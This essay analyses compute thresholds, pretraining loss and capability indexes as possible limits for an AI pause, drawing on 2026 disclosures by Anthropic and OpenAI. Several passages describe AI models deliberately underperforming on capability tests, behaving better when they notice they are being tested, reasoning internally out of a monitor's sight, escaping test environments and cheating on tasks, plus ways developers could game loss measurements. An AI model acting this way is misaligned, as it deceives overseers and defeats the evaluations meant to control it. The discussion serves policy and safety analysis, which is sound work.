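The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They first put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Then they assumed that capability depends on training compute and on the quality of the developer's methods:

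capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe. Across three generations of its Llama family, k averaged 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

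On this estimate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start takes about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. The table compares this with the slower 2024 estimate that Carlsmith cites, in which the compute needed halves every eight months, and with the faster rate that Ho and colleagues get from Llama 3.1 alone. The last column uses the same assumptions about H100s as before.

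| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 1,000 H100s after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 128 days |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 13 days |
| 20-fold (Llama 3.1 only) | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 hours |

The study's full uncertainty range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain each year. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, they estimated a ninefold gain, with a range of 3 to 40.

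The three-year figures may also be too low, because the calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Davidson points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many methods help large runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If most improvements are like this, labs' progress on their biggest runs will carry over only partly to a run a few hundred times smaller. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem but had too little data to test for it.

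Their estimates also suggest that a permanent limit at today's level of compute would slow the leaders substantially but not stop them, while people who want a pause usually want progress to stop. Frontier capability has been rising by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. With compute held fixed, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year, so a gain of 0.55 units would take about 22 months instead of 12. The range around the 0.3 estimate is again wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the limit might remove most of the progress or hardly any of it.

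### Anthropic's disclosure

Until December 2026, most of the evidence that a 10^26 FLOP threshold was becoming less meaningful came from estimates like these. That month, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier.

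*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Kaplan's explanation that better algorithms had come to dominate the growth in capability. As AI made research more productive, he said, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research. Kaplan added that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL use so much of it. His statement counts against limits on single runs, but leaves open whether a limit on a company's total compute would work.

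According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, his colleague Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models and had already failed to cover the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently than they do. This makes the recommendation more credible than it would be if the burden fell mainly on competitors.

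Readers quickly applied the news to international agreements. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for most proposals that rely on verifying compute. One of them, Plan A, would make advances in training methods public, because only large clusters could use them dangerously and inspectors would be watching all of those clusters. If frontier models need less compute than the plan assumed, smaller, unwatched clusters become dangerous sooner, and perhaps already are. Another reader concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so the pause could not last as long.

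Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of training runs, replied to backslashN that "most" allows exceptions. Anthropic's statement is consistent with its largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match the stronger Fable 5.2. He argued that the amount of compute required for dangerous capabilities is what matters for an agreement.

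He is probably right that a threshold of 10^26 would still cover some of the most capable models. But that only gives an agreement more time before the threshold becomes outdated. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that needs three times the permitted compute today will be trainable within the limit in about seven months.

The thread also shows how poorly outsiders can estimate training compute, on which such an agreement would depend. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure he tried a quarter of that, which required him to change his assumptions about numerical precision, model size, the amount of text and how fully Anthropic had used its chips. Labs usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, so an agreement would have to require disclosure and give somebody the right to check the figures.

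### Operations that a count can leave out

The approximation C = 6ND covers only pretraining. A drafter has to decide which other operations count, and that choice can determine whether a model exceeds the limit.

The model above has 10^12 active parameters and takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain. During RL, generating its attempts at tasks takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 10^13 tokens take 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer discards three quarters of the attempts and trains on the rest at the usual six operations per parameter for each token, that adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 9 × 10^25 FLOP if only pretraining counts, 1.05 × 10^26 if the RL updates also count, and 1.25 × 10^26 if generating the attempts counts too. California's law explicitly includes RL but does not specify whether this covers generating the attempts.

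Anthropic's low figures do not come from leaving RL out. McCandlish confirmed that they include it, according to backslashN.

Even when the totals are complete, two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ a lot in capability if their developers divided it differently, because an operation spent on RL may add more or less capability than one spent on pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with the labs' growing use of RL.

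Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, raises a similar question, and distillation depends on it. Suppose a small model with 10^11 parameters trains on 5 × 10^12 tokens written by a teacher ten times its size. Training the small model takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below every threshold in the table except the one for biology. But the teacher used 10^25 FLOP to write the text, and including that brings the total to 1.3 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold. The preamble to the EU AI Act does count compute used to generate synthetic data. However, a developer that obtained the text by querying a rival's model could not calculate the total, because it would not know that model's size.

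It is even harder to decide whether a distilled model's total should include the compute used to train its teacher. Leaving it out ignores the source of most of the small model's ability, but counting it means that every model distilled from a frontier model, including a shop's customer service bot, has at least the frontier model's total. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 avoided both results by covering models distilled from a frontier model only if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

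A lot of capability passes between developers in ways that counts of training compute do not measure. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Besides distilling the leaders' models, followers copy efficiency gains that the leaders have already proved, train on the same practice tasks and pick up leaked ideas. None of this adds to a follower's FLOP count, and copying an efficient method lowers it. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because the final training run does not reflect all the compute behind such a model. The compute that a follower needs may therefore be falling faster than sixfold.

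A count of training compute excludes compute used at inference. A reasoning model that works on a problem ten times as long uses about ten times as much compute for that answer, but no additional training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs would produce the next advances, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning.

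A drafter could limit the compute a company uses for a particular purpose, whatever the size of its training runs. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026, a panel convened by California's governor recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. According to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the plan would also let the state cap that amount. None of this is law yet. Such a cap fits Kaplan's account better than a limit on single runs does, because it applies to the compute that produces better algorithms. But it has the same difficulty as a ban on internal use, since auditors would have to separate AI research from a company's other work.

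### Whether lowering the threshold would be enough

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this and still argue that compute is a useful first filter, because it excludes the great majority of AI projects with almost no effort and lets regulators examine the rest more carefully. If efficiency gains weaken the filter, regulators can lower the threshold. The 2025 pause proposal includes an expert panel that would meet regularly to revise the limit.

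The first part of the defense is sound, because very few organizations can run 25,000 H100s for four months. Training compute is therefore about the simplest starting point for a regulator deciding whom to examine.

Governments have so far been slow to lower compute thresholds. The American figure was 10^26 in the executive order of October 2023, and it will still be 10^26 when New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Over that period, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 27 on the slower estimate and nearly 300 on the faster one. California's Department of Technology can advise on changing which developers SB 53 covers, but only the legislature can make the change. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The EU can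 act more quickly because, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note, the Commission can change the number without the full approval of Parliament.

Anthropic's proposed cut to 10^25 is large by legislative standards, but at a sixfold yearly gain it offsets only about 15 months of progress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has already attacked the same threshold in a draft federal bill that Anthropic wrote. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that in late November he called 10^25 about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27. He also said the costs would fall on smaller developers and give richer labs an edge.

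Anthropic's disclosure came four days later and weakens Sacks's comparison. The figure of 10^27 FLOP may be about right for the largest runs, but most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26, so the proposed line of 10^25 is less than ten times below them. A typical startup couldn't reach 10^25 either, since that takes 1,000 H100s most of a year. Sacks has a stronger case about what happens "eventually". If regulators kept lowering the line sixfold a year to hold capability constant, two more years would bring it to about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which the same 1,000 chips can do in eight days. The rule would then cover many companies that aren't trying to build a frontier model.

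Reporting laws can use a revenue test, like California's, to spare small firms the heavier duties. A pause meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system can't make the same exemption, because a small company that has learned to build one cheaply is one of the cases it most needs to cover.

A schedule for lowering the limit also needs a rate, and nobody knows the right rate well enough to write it into law years ahead. If a legislature lowered the limit sixfold each year but the compute needed for a given capability fell only 2.8-fold, then after three years the law would forbid runs using about a tenth of the compute needed for the original capability. If the compute needed fell 20-fold each year, the limit would be nearly 40 times too high after three years.

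Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest instead that testers run a broad set of capability tests on new models, and that the regulator lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous record. This avoids guessing in advance how quickly the compute needed will fall. But the regulator could lower the limit only after somebody had trained a more efficient model, and would need honest compute figures from developers, who normally keep them secret. Because the limit would depend on capability scores, whoever drafted the pause would still have to choose how to measure capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open which tests to use, and recommend a substantial safety margin until the tests become more reliable.

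## Pretraining loss and capability scores as the limit

A limit on FLOP has to keep falling because better methods get more capability out of the same compute. A limit on capability would avoid this problem, but it would require measuring capability, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how to do that. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favored pretraining loss, which is a pretrained model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wanted to rely more on tests of the finished model.

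Loss falls whenever pretraining improves, whether through more compute, better data or a better method. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, was unsure that loss was the right measure for pacing but preferred it to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency gains.

### How to calculate loss and perplexity

A language model goes through a text token by token and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score the model, engineers take the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

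loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Engineers also call the first quantity cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, so the loss is their average, 0.80. The perplexity is about 2.2, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. If a better model gave the second token 50% instead of 25%, the loss would fall to 0.63. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

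*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI calculates loss on a fixed set of data from its own codebase, which it keeps out of training. Its published figures therefore mostly measure how well its models predict OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and a more recent model reached about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

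### OpenAI's proposal

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later stages, such as RL, mostly bring them out. Benchmarks go out of date as models improve, but he expects progress in pretraining to remain informative. As evidence, he lists what OpenAI's models could do as their loss fell. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the last two rows of this table.

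| Loss on OpenAI's test set | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached when he wrote) | More such abilities, which he cannot name |

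He thinks AI research could follow mathematics, with many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he does not expect monitoring to improve as fast. He therefore proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and on a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior that they must reach before crossing it. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Further limits would follow. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he gave neither a first limit nor a date.

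His own table shows why the number is hard to choose. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator in 2023 who wanted to stop short of expert hacking would have had no reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.7 or 0.85. Mowshowitz also says the lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematics, because nearly everything else about the models was also improving.

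### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Pachocki acknowledged four weaknesses in the measure, which Mint's *Explained* quotes in full. The most practical is that labs use different test and training data, so their figures aren't comparable. Within days, Microsoft partly got around this by measuring its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission. The result was 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The comparison worked because Microsoft also uses OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called this a special case.

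Ranking models by loss per token can put them in the wrong order if they use different tokenizers. Suppose one lab's tokenizer divides 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.80 per token, or 200 in total. Another lab's tokenizer divides the same text into 200 longer tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.95 per token, or 190 in total. The second model looks worse per token but predicts the text better. Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes and converts it to base 2. The first model then gets 0.289 and the second 0.274, which ranks them correctly. A treaty could require this unit, but it would also need a common test set, which a trusted body would have to keep secret.

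Another weakness is that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, or even consistently to how often a model is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident each model is. A model that is nearly always right can have a high loss if it is extremely confident in its few mistakes.

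Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows how low loss can go. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable, so the minimum is above zero, and near that minimum a small fall in loss may reflect a large gain in ability. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the model's avoidable error if the minimum is 0.60, but only about a sixth if the minimum is 0.30. A regulator who set limits at equal intervals of loss could unknowingly allow much larger gains in ability at each step.

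The last weakness is that pretraining loss does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. Letting a model reason in writing, for instance, makes it far more capable without changing its loss. This was the main point of Kaplan's reply.

### How fast loss is falling

How soon a loss limit binds depends on how fast loss is falling, and it began falling faster in 2026. Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 33 months at the earlier rate and less than five at the later one. That isn't long to agree on a milestone and build the monitoring tools to meet it.

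The later line covers only part of one year, and there is an ordinary explanation for the kink. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, then use a backlog of computing power for a few larger runs. On this account, much of the fall was a one-time catch-up. OpenAI similarly gives most of the credit to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

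The catch-up explanation seems plausible, but it would not help someone drafting a limit much. Whatever the cause, a limit that looked years away in 2025 would have been months away in 2026, and a regulator who extrapolated from the slow years would have badly overestimated the time left.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit. The evidence in the table comes from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The scores are on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

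| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score | Under a rule that forbids loss below 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would forbid GPT-4.5 but allow o3, which is more capable. In Schauer's terms, the rule is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. To forbid o3, a regulator would have to raise the limit above 0.902, but GPT-4o's loss is only 0.002 away, a difference too small to rely on. o3's capability score is 22 points higher than GPT-4o's, while GPT-4.5, which improves on GPT-4o's loss by much more than o3 does, scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their capability scores are 130, 133 and 140.

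Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. This is a serious problem for a pause, because the regulator has to be confident that every permitted model is below the dangerous level. A model with mediocre loss could be above that level if it has had a great deal of RL.

Pachocki proposed a limit based on "perplexity and other measurements", not on loss alone, and he listed the omission of later training among its weaknesses. Kaplan's figures are also consistent with his distinction between creating abilities and bringing them out, since o3's skills may already have been latent in a base model like GPT-4o's. But a regulator would then have to set the loss limit at a low enough level of capability to allow for whatever RL might bring out later, and nobody could have told from GPT-4o's loss how large that allowance had to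 be.

### Goodhart's law

Kaplan's second objection applies Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. Loss has tracked progress in pretraining well partly because developers wanted it as low as possible and had no reason to distort it. Under a limit, a developer close to the line would want its measured loss to be higher. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks developers could change training to raise the measured loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

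Overconfidence is one way to do this. Suppose each token has only two possible values. One model is right 80% of the time and assigns its choices a probability of 80%, so its loss is 0.50. Another is right 90% of the time but assigns its choices 99.9%, and its loss is 0.69 because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. A rule that forbade any loss below 0.60 would stop the less accurate model and allow the more accurate one. An auditor with access to the second model could correct for this by lowering its stated confidence to 90%, which would reduce its loss to 0.33.

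Other methods are harder to correct for. OpenAI's test set is code, so a developer could leave much of the code out of pretraining, record a poor loss, and teach the model to program in the next stage. Or it could stop pretraining just short of the limit and train on the remaining text in a stage with a different name. Pachocki notes that new methods can blur the boundary between stages. A rule could require developers to report loss after the last training on ordinary text, but someone would have to inspect their training records to know when that was.

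### The push toward reinforcement learning

Kaplan also expects that if a limit on pretraining stops developers from improving the base model, they will put more effort into RL on smaller ones. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, an outside comment on the exchange, Lorica (2026) identifies this incentive as one of the proposal's two main problems.

The shift matters if RL is the riskier stage, as Kaplan thinks it may be. A badly designed RL task can reward cheating, and Anthropic, which trains on thousands of RL tasks, has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. IT之家 also reports scores from Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower is better. The scores fall as the pretrained models get larger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. On this evidence, a rule that kept base models small would keep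 them at the worse end of the range. But Kaplan cautions that models have also become more aware of being tested, so part of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they notice a test.

Kaplan grants that a stronger base model can do more reasoning internally, where a monitor can't read it. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains when asked to. A limit on loss would hold back this hidden reasoning, a large part of what worries Pachocki. So the choice is between models that have had more RL, with its flawed rewards, and models that can reason more without writing it out. Neither company has published conclusive evidence of which is worse.

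A separate limit on RL would remove the incentive to shift effort to RL, but drafters would also need a unit for measuring it. Compute is the obvious candidate, but a compute limit becomes outdated as RL methods improve.

### How a capability index works

An index of finished models avoids Kaplan's first objection because it includes whatever RL has added. Epoch AI designed its index to compare models over periods so long that individual benchmarks stop being useful. As Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains, it assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

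score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, one extra unit of capability raises the score to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to 95%.

C, D and a are all unknown at the start, so a program looks for the values that together best reproduce all the scores of many models on many benchmarks. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap. For example, the program can compare an old model with a new one if each has been tested on some of the same benchmarks as a third model.

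A regulator watching OpenAI's pretraining loss would have missed an acceleration that showed up in capability scores. Epoch's index began rising faster in 2024 because of OpenAI's models, as the blogger nostalgebraist observes in a LessWrong thread, but OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.02 a year between then and late 2025. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted large-scale RL later.

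### What goes wrong with an index

A benchmark becomes less useful for setting a limit once models score near its maximum. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 43.9%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that wasn't trained on the answers can't score much above 93%. Near the top, small differences in score also correspond to large differences in capability. In the formula above, a one-unit increase in capability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 88% only to 95%. A few faulty questions could therefore determine whether a model exceeded the limit.

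The people who maintain an index deal with this by adding harder benchmarks. But the program fits all the values together, so new tests and new models can change the scores of old ones. A model could be under the limit in March and over it in June without having changed. The units are arbitrary too. Lewis notes that Epoch's index once scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150, because Epoch changed the scale. A statute would have to name and freeze a particular version of the index, and a frozen index, like any other test, will eventually stop distinguishing between the most capable models.

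It also matters whose version of the index the law names. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, an online summary of how the index works. Outsiders couldn't recalculate a company's score from tests they hadn't seen, but public tests are easier to train for or to fail on purpose.

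A model's general capability score may not reflect the ability that matters most. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models do better on programming tests than their general scores would suggest, and worse on mathematics, although the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. If the fear is that AI will speed up AI research, programming ability probably matters more than the average. Two models with the same general score could differ quite a bit in how much they help build the next one.

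Lewis's more basic objection is that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts of the thing measured, as one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer. Equal steps on the index may not mean equal gains in capability, because their sizes depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes, and other curves can fit benchmark data just as well. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where nobody can say whether going from 85 to 100 is the same gain in intelligence as going from 130 to 145.

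Lewis adds that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change along with the models. If progress had stalled but each new benchmark separated models over a narrower range of ability, scores could keep rising at the old rate. Correcting for this mathematically requires assuming that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, which he doubts. He thinks loss has the same defect, and compares it to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it.

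Lewis's argument is a bigger problem for pacing proposals and breakout times than for a simple ceiling. A fixed ceiling requires only that the index put models in roughly the right order, and Lewis accepts that benchmarks usually do. Kaplan's example of o3 and GPT-4.5 also depends only on order. But a speed limit, such as ten points a year, depends on ten points meaning as much now as they will later. So does a safety margin, such as a ceiling 20 points below the level at which models become dangerous.

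### Testing for dangerous abilities directly

A regulator could test for the abilities that cause concern instead of measuring general capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with help from a model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Several developers have published frameworks that name abilities they would consider intolerable without enough safeguards, and that connect test results to decisions about development and release.

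A limit based on these tests would match the purpose of a pause much more closely than one based on loss or an index. It would allow a model that was very good at history but useless for weapons. But Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that rules based on capability depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to fill that role.

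Capability scores are hard to use as a limit partly because a test can show more easily that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. When a novice succeeds at a task with a model's help, the model fairly clearly has the ability to help, but when the novice fails, a better prompt or a more patient user might still have succeeded. Developers nevertheless justify releases partly by pointing to tests that their models failed. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that this evidence is disappearing as models pass the available tests. It suggests giving models problems that no human has solved, which would provide some tests that models still fail. But AI systems solved many famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so models may soon pass these tests too.

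A developer, or the model itself, may also lower the scores on purpose. Companies now want high scores because they attract customers, but under a ceiling they would want low ones. A developer could train a model to answer certain kinds of questions wrongly, or neglect to use the best prompts. The model might underperform unasked if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. METR looked for this when it evaluated GPT-5. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. The same review found many cases of the model cheating.

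METR's method depended on METR being able to read the model's reasoning and on the developer answering honestly. Pachocki expects methods for auditing models to get worse as models become more aware that they are being tested or trained, the Free Press Journal reports. A model that recognizes a test can behave differently during it. Pretraining loss has an advantage here that Kaplan's objections don't undermine. Before RL, a base model has not been trained to pursue goals, so it is less likely to hide how well it can predict text, although its developer may still hide this.

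Loss can also be measured earlier. The training program calculates a version of it throughout pretraining, so a developer can watch the figure approach the limit and stop training before it gets there. An index score or a weapons test requires a model that can already do the tasks. Testers can examine intermediate versions, but if one of them exceeds the limit, the forbidden model already exists. The regulator can then order the developer to lock it up or delete it, but that is too late if someone has already stolen the model or it has escaped during the test.

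### A limit relative to human ability

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports that the limits would evolve over time, and that a developer would have to show it had suitable safeguards before crossing each threshold. The common measure would combine loss with other evaluations. Altman and Brockman argued that even an AI perfectly aligned with human goals could escape human control if it was far beyond human understanding. They would rather not build superintelligence at all than give up control of humanity's future.

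Unlike a permanent ceiling, an evolving limit can rise as safeguards improve. But the proposal lacks most of what a rule needs. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) objects that it names no figure, deadline or arbiter and gives governments no role.

The two main measures also don't show how far a model is from human ability. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, a task people do badly and rarely need to do. Epoch's index compares language models with one another. A limit set relative to human ability would need tests that people also take, but once a model has beaten the best people on every test, those tests can't show how far ahead it is. Chess programs partly avoid this problem because they can play one another, but most useful work isn't a contest between two players. Altman and Brockman had already suggested an annual cap on the most powerful AI in May 2023, according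 to Infobae. An annual cap needs equal steps, so Lewis's objection applies directly to it.

### Several measures together

Faisal reports that Kaplan would keep sharing loss data but replace a single limit on loss with a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Lorica likewise wants AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring to get as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

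The measures have different faults, so gaming all of them should be harder than gaming one. A developer that distorts its loss will still have a high score on the index, and one that trains its model to fail benchmarks may still have a suspiciously low loss.

A law that limits both pretraining loss and capability scores also has to specify what happens when the two measures disagree. Suppose it sets a minimum loss of 0.89 and a maximum index score of 140. If it forbids any model that crosses either limit, it stops o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 out of the four models in Kaplan's table. If it forbids only models that cross both, it stops none of the four, because GPT-4.5 scores only 137 and the other three have losses above 0.89.

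The choice matters more as the number of measures grows. Suppose three tests each wrongly flag 10% of harmless models and miss 20% of dangerous ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| A model must stop if it fails | Harmless models stopped | Dangerous models allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three tests | 27% | 0.8% |
| At least two | 2.8% | 10% |
| All three | 0.1% | 49% |

Real mistakes would not be independent, because a model that recognizes tests could do misleadingly well or badly on all of them. The figures for dangerous models are therefore probably too optimistic. The trade-off would remain, and a legislature would still have to pick a row. People who think one dangerous model could be catastrophic will choose the first row and accept stopping more than a quarter of harmless projects.

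A bundle of measures can give a clear legal line if the law fixes each limit and how to combine them, but some of the measures cannot yet support a fixed number. METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic was 1.3 to 3, so nobody could have said whether the company had crossed a limit of 2. Evasion of monitoring has no agreed unit, and a pass against one monitoring system may be weak evidence of how a model would do against another. The condition for lifting a limit is also unsettled. Kaplan believes that stronger monitoring models can keep track of specific misconduct, such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, but neither he nor Pachocki has said how good a monitor must be before developers may continue.

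Officials could instead weigh all the evidence and decide each case. They could then treat o3 and GPT-4.5 sensibly, and notice when a developer's loss and benchmark scores are inconsistent. But that is licensing, which still needs a simple number to determine who must apply. That number would be loss, compute or an index score, and the licensing system would have the faults of whichever one the drafter chose.

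## How a pause could fail to slow progress

Even if every developer covered by a pause obeys its limit, AI may still advance faster than the pause's supporters intended. Suppose the next big gain in capability would take 12 months without a pause. If it takes 18 months with one, the pause has slowed progress, though perhaps by less than supporters hoped. If it still takes 12, the pause has had no effect. If it takes 18 but a more reckless developer achieves it, or most of the progress comes in a rush at the end, the pause may have made matters worse. Critics sometimes treat a pause as useless or harmful after showing only that it would slow progress less than its supporters expect.

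### Research under a compute cap

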